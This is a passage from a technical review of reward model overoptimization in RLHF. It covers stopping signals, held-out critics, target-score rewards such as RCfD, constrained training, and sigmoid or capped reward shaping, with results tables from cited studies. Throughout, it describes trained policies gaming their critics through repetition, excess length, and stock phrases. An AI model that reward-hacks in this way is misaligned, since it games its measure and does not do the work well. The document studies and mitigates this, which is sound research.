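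Trusted examples are not enough to determine θ either, because they show only how a few good outputs score, while θ depends on how the two rewards compare across all policies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a more expensive measure of true reward, such as expert judgment. Another obstacle is that a language model's state is the entire text so far, so its occupancy measure would need an entry for every possible text and next word.

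A rough substitute would be to watch how quickly the score rises with √KL, but this might give little warning. In the Anthropic experiments, the score rose almost linearly with √KL, even in runs where a second critic's scores had started to fall behind.

### Reference scores, held-out critics and human ratings

A second critic can serve as a stopping signal if the policy never trains against it. The developer splits the human comparisons in two, trains one critic on each half, optimizes the policy against the first and tracks its score on the second. Adding the second critic's score to the reward would make it useless as a stopping signal, because the policy would then learn to exploit both critics.

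| Stopping signal | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | Trusted examples, scored once by the training critic | Cannot reveal the training critic's errors on new outputs |
| Held-out critic | Some of the comparison data, and regular scoring of new outputs | Misses errors that both critics make |
| Fresh human ratings | People to judge outputs from several points in training | Slow and expensive, and raters can be fooled too |

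The Anthropic team used this split for critics and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two critics' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the held-out critic gave lower scores. Larger critics were more robust. The team warned that the test was inconclusive because both critics might fail in the same way.

If the held-out critic shares some of the learned critic's error, the developer stops later. In the earlier example, the learned critic's score rises by 1.2 for every unit of d (the square root of the KL divergence), while the gain in true quality is d(1 − 0.25d). The learned critic's error is the difference, 0.2d + 0.25d². Suppose the held-out critic's score equals true quality plus a share c of that error, and the developer stops when this score peaks.

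| Share of the error, c | Stop at d = | Gain in true quality at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | −0.44 |
| 1 | Never | Keeps falling |

A small overlap between the critics' errors does little harm, but if they share half the error, the policy ends up worse than it started, even though the held-out score rises until training stops. Only errors that grow during training matter here. As *Rubric Dropout* points out, a fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole curve up or down without changing when the curves diverge.

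Training critics separately does not make their errors independent. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five critics on the same data with different random seeds and gave each output the lowest of the five scores. This protects against an error only if at least one critic avoids it. They saw no overoptimization with best-of-n. Using the lowest score also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, but eliminated it only when they added a small KL penalty.

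Critics can also make the same errors because they follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against lists of criteria. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers against the same lists. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so stopping at its peak would not have ended any run much sooner, while the panel's score peaked midway. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

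The panel would therefore have been a useful stopping signal, but it also missed some problems. With a stronger training judge, its score kept improving to the end of training. Judges that used the lists preferred the trained model, but judges that assessed the answers without the lists preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No judge that relied on those lists, however capable, could have shown when to stop.

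Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without them. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Because the gap depends on the criteria, it probably misses whatever they omit.

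Other teams have used evidence other than the score to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking, which gave better results with an ordinary reward model than a KL penalty did. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs based on their scores on downstream tests. In a simulated mix of healthy and overoptimized runs, 98 percent of the runs it flagged were overoptimized, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms. Neither result shows how such signals compare with a reference score.

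Human ratings of snapshots from the training run remain the most direct check, though people can share a critic's errors, since the critic learned from human choices. A held-out critic can reduce the number of ratings needed if the developer uses the gap between the two critics' scores to decide when to start collecting ratings, instead of waiting for the held-out score to peak. The gap doesn't show exactly where true quality peaks, but in the example with c = 0.5, the training critic already scores the policy 0.7 points higher than the held-out critic does at that peak (d = 2), while the held-out score keeps rising until d = 4.4.

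## Reinforcement learning that aims for a reference score

A developer can change the reward so that the policy gains nothing by scoring above the trusted examples, instead of halting training when it reaches their scores. The closest direct test of this idea is Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), Rita and colleagues' version of the target rule.

### The squared-gap reward

For a prompt x, let y be the policy's output, y_d a demonstration for the same prompt and r the critic's score. The reward is

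R(x, y) = −(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))²

Rita and colleagues trained the policy on this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. They added no KL penalty.

The penalty applies to each output, so the policy cannot satisfy it by mixing high and low scores. If the policy's scores on a prompt have mean m and variance v, and the demonstration scores s, then

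average reward = −(m − s)² − v

With s = 2, a policy that scores 1 half the time and 3 the other half gets −1 on average, while a policy that always scores 2 gets 0. The halting rule treats these two policies alike.

Training on the squared gap also doesn't reproduce the spread of human scores. Suppose half of people's answers to a prompt score 1 and half score 3, and the policy cannot predict which score the demonstration will have. If the policy always scores 2, it gets an average reward of −1. If it scores 1 half the time and 3 half the time, as people do, it gets −2, so training favours a score that no human answer has.

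Rita and colleagues compared RCfD with unrestricted PPO, with PPO plus a KL penalty, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the demonstrations word by word. A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model judged the outputs by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had written the text. In the first two experiments, the judge also saw one human-written example, because without one it gave even the demonstrations very low marks. Rita and colleagues call these measures "highly biased by the prompts" and consider them useful mainly for detecting extreme failures, so small differences in the results below mean little.

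### Matching the likelihood of human text

In the first experiment, the critic was a frozen copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It scored a text by the average log-probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word). The policy started as the same model. Each prompt was the first 64 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, and the demonstration was the rest of the passage, up to 320 tokens.

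| Text | Average log-probability per token | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | −1.95 | 73% |
| Original model | −2.28 | 20% |
| Unrestricted PPO | −0.19 | 1% |
| RCfD | −1.94 | 33% |

A score of −0.19 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.83, compared with 0.14 for human text. The unrestricted policy reached that score by repeating its prompt over and over. RCfD avoided this, and its score stayed at the human level even in texts much longer than those in training. The original model's score fell as its texts grew longer, and supervised fine-tuning barely reduced this decline.

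RCfD matched the human score to within 0.01, but the judge classified only a third of its texts as human-written. One continuation, about a historic stone house in Illinois, was fluent but said that both the house and its builder were members of the county's historic register. A likelihood score doesn't reliably catch this kind of mistake.

Making the original model's word choices slightly less random achieved the same result without further training. Either lowering the sampling temperature to 0.96 or dropping the least likely words gave a score of −1.96 and the same 33 percent. RCfD's advantage is that the demonstrations set its target, while a developer has to find the right sampling setting by trial and error.

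### Movie reviews

In the second experiment, the policy continued positive movie reviews from their first ten tokens. The critic was a small classifier that scored how positive a review was, and the rest of the original review was the demonstration.

| Method | Critic's score | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Original model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
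| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Unrestricted PPO | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| PPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| PPO, KL penalty of 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

This is the clearest evidence that aiming for a reference score can prevent a collapse. Unrestricted training almost eliminated natural-sounding reviews, while RCfD made the reviews more positive and kept them as natural as the original model's. RCfD also beat supervised fine-tuning on both positivity and naturalness, so using the critic improved the reviews more than imitation alone did.

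With a KL penalty of 0.1, the policy scored half a point above the demonstrations and did at least as well as RCfD on both measures, so the results don't show that quality peaks at the reference score. The limit lowered performance only slightly here, by at most 1 percentage point on one measure and 6 on the other.

RCfD's practical advantage was that it had no penalty strength to tune. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 gave noticeably different policies, and Rita and colleagues found the good settings only by running many. Choosing among the policies also requires some measure of true quality, which RCfD does not need.

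### Reddit summaries

In the third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model summarized Reddit posts. The critic was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on several sets of human preferences. The trusted examples were about 22,000 summaries that raters had confidently preferred when comparing two generated summaries, so people had not necessarily written them.

| Method | Critic's score | Tokens | Good summary | Accurate | Natural | Verbose |
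|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 91% | 80% | 41% |
| Original model | 0.45 | 115 | 56% | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 70% | 50% | 74% |
| Unrestricted PPO | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| PPO, KL penalty of 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| RCfD with a length target | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 40% |

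Unrestricted training produced summaries that scored 1.5 points above the trusted examples, but the judge still rated them at least as highly as RCfD's for overall success, accuracy and naturalness. They were also shorter. RCfD hit its target, but there was no visible overoptimization to prevent. Rita and colleagues suggest that the critic was good enough to train against without restriction.

The judge may also have missed a decline. It gave nearly every trained policy marks close to 100 percent, so the marks barely distinguish the policies. It also rated the trained policies' summaries as more natural than the trusted examples, although it was supposed to assess whether a person had obviously written each summary.

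The critic's training data included this collection of Reddit summaries, so the critic may have learned to give these examples unusually high scores. If so, the target was higher than their quality justified. A model fine-tuned to imitate the examples scored only 0.03, more than 4 points below them. Inflated scores could explain that gap, but so could poor imitation, since the judge also rated the model's summaries lower.

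The most revealing result is that RCfD's summaries were more than three times as long as the trusted examples, even though their average scores were within 0.03 points of each other. As the four-output example showed, very different outputs can have the same average score, and here the difference was noticeable without a judge.

### Several targets at once

To fix the length, Rita and colleagues added a second score, the negative of the number of tokens, and trained the policy to match the trusted example on both scores.

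The two gaps need a common scale before they can be added. A gap of 10 tokens contributes 100 to a sum of squares, while a gap of 1 point on the critic's scale contributes 1, so training would push the policy almost entirely toward matching length. Rita and colleagues standardized each squared gap so that neither dominates just because of its units.

With both targets, the average length fell from 138 tokens to 39 and the share of verbose summaries fell from 87 to 40 percent, while the other ratings barely changed. The total difference between the policy's four ratings and those of the trusted examples fell from 0.76 to 0.30, and nearly all of that drop came from verbosity. The other 0.30 remained because the judge rated the policy's summaries better than the examples for success, accuracy and naturalness. This measure counts being better than the examples as an error, so it shows how closely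 a policy matches them, not how good it is.

Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for each token could reach a similar result. With a penalty of 0.005, the summaries averaged 50 tokens and scored 4.68, and their ratings differed from those of the examples by the same 0.30. Finding that penalty took a series of training runs, whereas the two-target version of RCfD had no such weight to tune.

A stopping rule works less well with two targets because the two scores may reach their reference levels at different times. Rita and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on the trusted examples and then trained it with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Its average output length grew from 44 tokens at the start to about 70 by step 200 and 128 by step 4,000. Its critic score rose from 3.64 at step 200 to 3.84 at the end. The score was approaching the examples' 4.14 while the length moved away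 from their 40 tokens, so no stopping point matched both.

Each added target removes one way for the policy to differ from the trusted examples, but developers can only add targets for differences they have thought to measure. Length is easy to notice and count, whereas a tendency to sound confident or to leave out awkward facts would need its own critic.

### Thresholds from measured quality

An earlier method also trains a policy towards several target scores, but sets them by measuring true quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) first find each critic's proxy point, the score at which true quality peaks. They then train a policy to reach those scores while staying as close as possible to the base policy.

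The method combines both aims in a single formula, called a Lagrangian. For critics 1 to N, with average scores v₁ to v_N and thresholds θ₁ to θ_N, it is

L = −KL(π‖π₀) + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ − θᵢ)

The weights μᵢ, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training:

1. The policy writes a batch of outputs, and each critic's average score is compared with its threshold.

2. If an average is too low, that critic's weight rises. If it is too high, the weight falls.

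3. The policy takes a step that increases L with the current weights, and the process repeats.

For example, suppose the threshold is 2 and each weight moves by half the gap between the threshold and the average score. An average score of 1.4 raises the weight by 0.3, and a later average of 2.2 lowers it by 0.1. If the weights are held fixed, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(μ₁r₁ + … + μ_N r_N). This is the exponential reweighting described earlier, with a separate strength for each critic.

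The team tried two main variants. The inequality variant requires each critic's average score to be at least its threshold, and no weight can fall below zero. Once the policy passes a critic's threshold, that critic stops counting, but training on the other critics may still raise its score because nothing pushes it back down. The equality variant allows negative weights, which reward the policy for lowering a score that has risen above its threshold.

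Both variants control only the average score, so they allow a mixture of very high and very low scores, as the halting rule does. However, the KL term discourages unnecessary changes.

### The DailyDialog experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues tested their method on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. GPT-2, a small early language model, read part of a conversation and wrote the next reply. One critic was METEOR, a formula that measures how closely the words of a reply match the human reply. The other was a classifier that gave 1 point if the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

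They defined true quality as the average of six automatic measures, three of overlap with the human reply and three of variety or length. They chose measures that would rise and then fall as the two critics' scores increased, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests how well the method controls overoptimization once it occurs, but not how often overoptimization occurs or what people would think of the replies.

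To find the proxy points, the team trained policies on one critic at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both scores and the quality measure throughout. They first found the score at which quality peaked for each critic separately. Then they fitted a surface to all the data, with quality as a function of the two scores, and took its highest point. This joint peak was at a METEOR score of about 0.23 and an intent score of about 0.48.

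The joint peak differed from the separate ones because the critics' scores are correlated. Training on one critic also changes the other's score, so the best stopping point for each depends on the other's score. Policies trained towards the joint thresholds did better than policies trained towards the separate ones.

Both main variants did better than ordinary PPO, whose weights the team had tuned using as many runs as the search for proxy points took. The equality variant did slightly better than the inequality variant, perhaps because the latter's intent score kept rising past its threshold. The equality variant was also more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

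Another version came closer to setting a limit on the scores. It maximized both scores while keeping each average below its threshold. The scores stayed below the thresholds, but quality was lower than with the two main variants. The team attributes this to unstable training, since the objective pushes the scores up and the constraints push them back down.

The exact thresholds mattered. When the team lowered them by 10 percent, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. Raising them by 10 percent led the policy to optimize the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. Ten percent is a large change in this experiment, because the intent scores in the team's plots range only from about 0.42 to 0.52.

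These thresholds could not have come from the human replies. Both critics score a reply by comparing it with the human one, so the human reply itself gets a perfect intent score and a nearly perfect METEOR score. Limits near 1 would have had no effect on policies whose quality peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. A reference-score rule makes sense only if the critic can score a trusted example without comparing it to itself.

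The team also tried a squared-gap reward like RCfD's, with the proxy points as fixed targets. It did worse than the two main variants, and they point out that its fixed weights for the two critics are hard to choose. The intent critic may have added to the problem, because it scores each reply 0 or 1 while its target is 0.48. A reply with the right intent loses (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 and one with the wrong intent loses 0.48² = 0.23, so this part of the reward favours getting the intent wrong. A squared-gap reward therefore needs a critic with graded scores, which a constraint on the average score does not require.

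Finding proxy points by training many policies takes a lot of computing, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them within a single run. With two critics, they kept three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. They trained the policy to each pair, measured true quality there, and replaced the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the triangle. This saved a lot of computing and gave good results, though one run settled on a local peak instead of the best one. The search also worked with a third critic. But it requires measuring true quality repeatedly, and the team lists the need for such measurements as a weakness of all their methods.

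### Constrained training with learned reward models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the equality variant as a baseline in a more typical setting. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and the gold model had 8 billion parameters. The critics had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model.

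Dai and colleagues set the threshold for a critic by repeatedly training policies without limits, noting the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, and choosing the most cautious of those values. Constrained training then held the proxy score near the threshold as intended, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when overoptimization begins.

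The threshold came from measurements of quality in the same setting, so it should work better than a reference score taken from trusted examples alone. The method enforced this threshold, but holding the average score fixed did not keep true quality constant.

Their explanation of overoptimization suggests why. They trained each critic both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data, then called a response unsupported if it contained a token to which the critic assigned an extremely low probability. In three runs of ordinary PPO, the critic agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of comparisons between supported responses, but only 58 to 62 percent of comparisons between unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common during training, and a policy can shift towards them without changing its average score.

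Dai and colleagues' own method gives a low value to unsupported tokens and leaves the other values unchanged. The proxy and gold scores rose together for all three critics with this method.

The comparison does not settle how well constrained training works. The team was testing a rival method, and they changed the way of keeping the multipliers within bounds because the original adjusted too slowly in their short runs. Training was unstable, and response lengths varied unpredictably. A better implementation might have kept quality steadier. Their test with GPT-4o as the judge did not include constrained training.

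### A band between two reference scores

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested a separate limit for each prompt, using newer models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their task combines a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Models trained only on the result of that check learn to meet the constraints while neglecting the request. When asked for an explanation containing five numbers, one frontier model returned little more than the numbers.

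To protect the answer, the method CALIF adds a second score, the average log-probability of the response given the request without the constraints. The critic is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It also supplies two reference responses for each prompt, one written with the constraints and one without. Their scores set the lower and upper ends of a band:

- Below the band, a response earns only the fraction of constraints it meets.
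- Inside the band, it earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the band, it earns nothing.

Suppose the band runs from −1.8 to −1.2 and a response meets two of three constraints. The response earns 0.67 with a score of −2.5, 0.77 with a score of −1.5, and 0 with a score of −0.7. The upper end of the band works much like the exclusion rule, with a separate threshold for each prompt.

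For the smallest model, Yoon and colleagues removed each end of the band in turn. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the responses answered the request.

| Reward | Constraints met | Answer quality (1–10) | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
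| Band with no upper end | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Band with no lower end | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Full band | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus with no limit led to long, repetitive text, as unrestricted training on likelihood did for Rita and colleagues. The band's upper limit raised quality by half a point but lowered performance on the constraints by about 2 percentage points. This is direct evidence that a limit at a reference score can help when nothing else changes.

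The lower limit mattered more than the upper one. Without it, quality fell as far as it did with no likelihood reward, because the pressure to meet the constraints pushed likelihood down, away from the upper limit. When a policy trains on several rewards, an upper limit on one does not protect against damage from another.

Across five model settings, the full band raised the share of constraints met from 27.0 to 34.6 percent, while average quality barely changed, from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on the constraints alone raised the share met to 44.9 percent but lowered quality to 2.96. For the smallest model, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve quality left almost no improvement on the constraints, with 23.0 percent met.

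These references are the model's own responses, so the band is designed to preserve quality more than to improve it. On two of the models, a bonus for responses that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average gave higher quality than the band (5.43 against 5.23 on one model and 5.32 against 4.95 on the other). The judge had an advantage on this measure because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. The policies trained with it met fewer constraints than those trained with the band.

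## Bounded and saturating rewards

The target rule takes reward away from outputs that score above the reference. A milder approach gives these outputs full reward but little or nothing extra for going higher. The simplest version caps the score r at a ceiling c, giving min(r, c), which is the clipping rule applied during training. A smoother version passes the score through a curve that flattens out.

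### What a hard ceiling does

Basic reinforcement learning samples several outputs for a prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each change is proportional to the output's advantage, its reward minus the average. Suppose four outputs score 0, 1, 3 and 7.1, and the ceiling or reference score is 2. The table shows each output's advantage under four reward functions.

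| Reward | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Scores 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, r | −2.78 | −1.78 | 0.23 | 4.33 |
| Hard ceiling, min(r, 2) | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sigmoid, σ(r − 2) | −0.41 | −0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(r − 2) | −1.19 | −0.37 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

With raw scores, 95 percent of the upward push goes to the output scoring 7.1. With the ceiling, the outputs scoring 3 and 7.1 get the same push, so training no longer favors one over the other. But the output scoring 7.1 still becomes more likely, while those below the ceiling become less likely. If all four outputs scored above 2, every advantage would be zero and training on that prompt would stop.

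This reward gives a policy that always scores 7.1 the same amount as one that always scores 2, so only a KL penalty would pull the higher-scoring policy back. The average score can also keep rising past the ceiling, because on prompts where the policy still scores below 2, it may learn a stock phrase that the critic overrates and then use it on other prompts too.

With a KL penalty and ideal training, outputs scoring above the ceiling would keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model, as they do when clipping is used in selection. For β = 1 and a ceiling of 2, the probability of an output scoring 7.1 relative to one scoring 0 would rise by a factor of 7.4, instead of about 1,200 without the ceiling.

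*ODIN* (2024) tests limiting the critic's scores to a fixed range from −c to c. A well-chosen c improved results for answers about as long as the starting model's. Setting c to 1 could hinder learning, and finding a good value took careful tuning. The need for tuning is unsurprising, because a critic's scores have no natural zero.

### Rewards that fade out

Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt gives the scores the zero point they lack. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards both do this, and they flatten gradually above the reference. The next table shows how much reward one more point of score adds at various distances from the reference.

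| Score minus reference | Hard ceiling at the reference | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | drops from 1 to 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Far above the reference score, the sigmoid and log-sigmoid curves have almost the same shape. Far below it, the log-sigmoid rises by nearly one point for each point of critic score, while the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the policy gains little reward for improving its worst outputs. Both curves always increase, so the highest-scoring output still gets the highest reward.

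*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid from a definition of a good output as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference output for the same prompt.

1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that output y is good is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref is the reference output's score.

2. The aim is a policy that writes what the base policy would write, given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y|x) × P(good). Raising P(good) to the power 1/β makes the strength adjustable.

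3. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β leads, as before, to probabilities proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(u/β).

4. The two match if u = log P(good), which is log σ(r − r_ref).

For example, suppose people would prefer one output to the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second output's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01.

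The derivation explains why a good output should gain little from scoring even higher. But it assumes that the critic's probabilities are right, so it does not protect against an output that the critic wrongly scores as good.

The references in these experiments came from a model rather than from people. For helpfulness, the team estimated the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores from 64 sampled responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A human demonstration would work equally well mathematically, but the 85th percentile has a practical advantage. The base policy reaches it about once in seven tries, whereas a demonstration could score far above or below anything the policy produces.

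The team trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO against critics with 220 million parameters. At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a PaLM 2 chat model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the critics, so it may share some of their errors. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

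Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimum. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 for all prompts did worse than raw scores, which is good evidence for setting a separate threshold for each prompt.

The log-sigmoid also helps when combining several critics. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. The two answers have the same total raw score. The sum of log-sigmoids favours the balanced answer because it corresponds to the probability of being good in both respects, which is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other.

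### A comparison of reward shaping methods

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose the centered sigmoid under the name Preference as Reward (PAR). By default it averages over ten reference responses from the supervised model, the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the references

The reward is the critic's estimate of how often people would prefer the new output to the starting model's. Using one reference output from the starting model worked about as well as using ten, but a sigmoid without a reference did much worse.

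The team trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They first capped the raw score at different fixed ceilings, including 5.0. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy score and improved the win rate. This is direct evidence that a hard ceiling can limit overoptimization, although 5.0 was not the score of any trusted example.

They then compared several ways of reshaping the reward, but not the fixed ceiling. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy after one pass through the data. The length-corrected win rate compares each policy with the supervised model, so 50 percent means no improvement.

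| Reward | Win rate | Length relative to the supervised model | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no further training | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipped at running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
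| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Centered sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

The enormous differences mostly reflect which runs had collapsed by the end. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on peak performance, so an unshaped run stopped at the right moment would have had a far better win rate than 0.1 percent. PAR's main benefit is that it gives a longer period in which to stop training with good results. Its win rate stayed high through a second pass over the data, while that of the running minimum and maximum declined. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when PAR's reward levels off, because the win rate was also high around that point.

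The log-sigmoid's poor result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried many strengths of the KL penalty and found that the log-sigmoid needed a weaker one than raw scores to reach the same KL divergence. A comparison at a single penalty strength can therefore favour one curve for reasons unrelated to its shape.

PAR also keeps rewarding higher scores past the point where the critic becomes unreliable. Across the methods, the critic's predicted preference tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. At that score, the sigmoid's slope is still almost two-thirds of its maximum.

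### Limits that follow the policy

Clipping at the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation probably fails because the limit moves with the policy's own scores. If the standard deviation stays at 1, the upper limit is 1 when the scores average 0, and 7 once training has raised the average to 6. Scoring above the current average always brings more reward, so the limit slows the policy but never removes its incentive to raise its scores. Standardized scores have the same flaw. PAR's limit stays fixed because its reference responses come from a frozen model.

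The running minimum and maximum complicate this explanation, since they also come from the policy's scores, yet this method reached 67.0 percent. This may be because they include scores from earlier in training. If the range of scores seen so far grows from 10 points to 20, each extra point adds half as much to the scaled reward, and the lowest early scores keep the bottom of the scale in place. The limit still moves, however, which might be why the win rate fell during the second pass.

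*InfAlign* (2024) and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replace a score with its percentile among the base policy's outputs for the same prompt, as Khalaf and colleagues did for best-of-n. This quantile reward always lies between 0 and 1, and stretching the critic's scale does not change it. An output that outscores everything in the base distribution gets 1, whether the margin is a tenth of a point or ten points. PAR with many references is a smoothed version of this. A developer could instead compute percentiles among trusted examples if each prompt had enough of them.

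### Overoptimization or unstable training

Fu and colleagues offer another explanation for PAR's success. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy to predict the reward that an unfinished output will eventually get. Large rewards lead to large squared errors in these predictions, which destabilize the network's training. Poor predictions then distort the advantages, and the policy's updates become too large. In their experiments, the value network's loss was much steadier with PAR.

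The paper supports this with a proof that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. At its setting of γ = 0.999, that limit is one million, so it guarantees very little. If we ignore the KL penalty, a simpler argument gives a much tighter limit, because the variance of a single final reward between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

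Some of the failures look like instability. In a second set of experiments, on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma2-9B was trained with PPO on raw scores. At first its proxy score rose while its win rate fell. Then the proxy score collapsed too, and the win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented both stages. Overoptimization explains the first stage but not the second, because a policy that exploits its critic should keep scoring well.

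Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value network, so it offers a way to separate the two explanations. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group average. The effect of PAR was smaller with this method:

- With Gemma2-2B, training was stable on both rewards.
- With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate on raw scores fell from about 68 to 52 percent while the proxy score rose. With PAR it ended near 62 percent.
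- With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at about 84 percent compared with 81.

So the value network probably accounts for much of the benefit under PPO, but not all of it, because the Llama run overoptimized without one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on raw scores with a variant of GRPO, and it also overoptimized without a value network. On a test of mental health counselling, quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

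The first comparison also provides evidence against stability as the only explanation. Standardization kept the rewards at a moderate scale, which should have suited the value network, yet the policy collapsed almost completely.

### How normalization can undo a limit

Another possible cause of the weaker effect under GRPO is that standard GRPO, which Fu and colleagues used, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This cancels most of the flattening. Suppose the policy has moved far above a reference score of 2, and five outputs in a group score between 6 and 8. Their flattened rewards are nearly equal, but dividing by the small standard deviation spreads the advantages out again.

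| Score | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, after dividing | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Sigmoid, before dividing | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Sigmoid, after dividing | −1.71 | −0.46 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 1.07 |

The sigmoid leaves almost no incentive to score higher, but the division makes the incentive nearly as strong as with raw scores. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that, within a group, the normalized advantage always increases with the reward, whatever the outputs' real quality.

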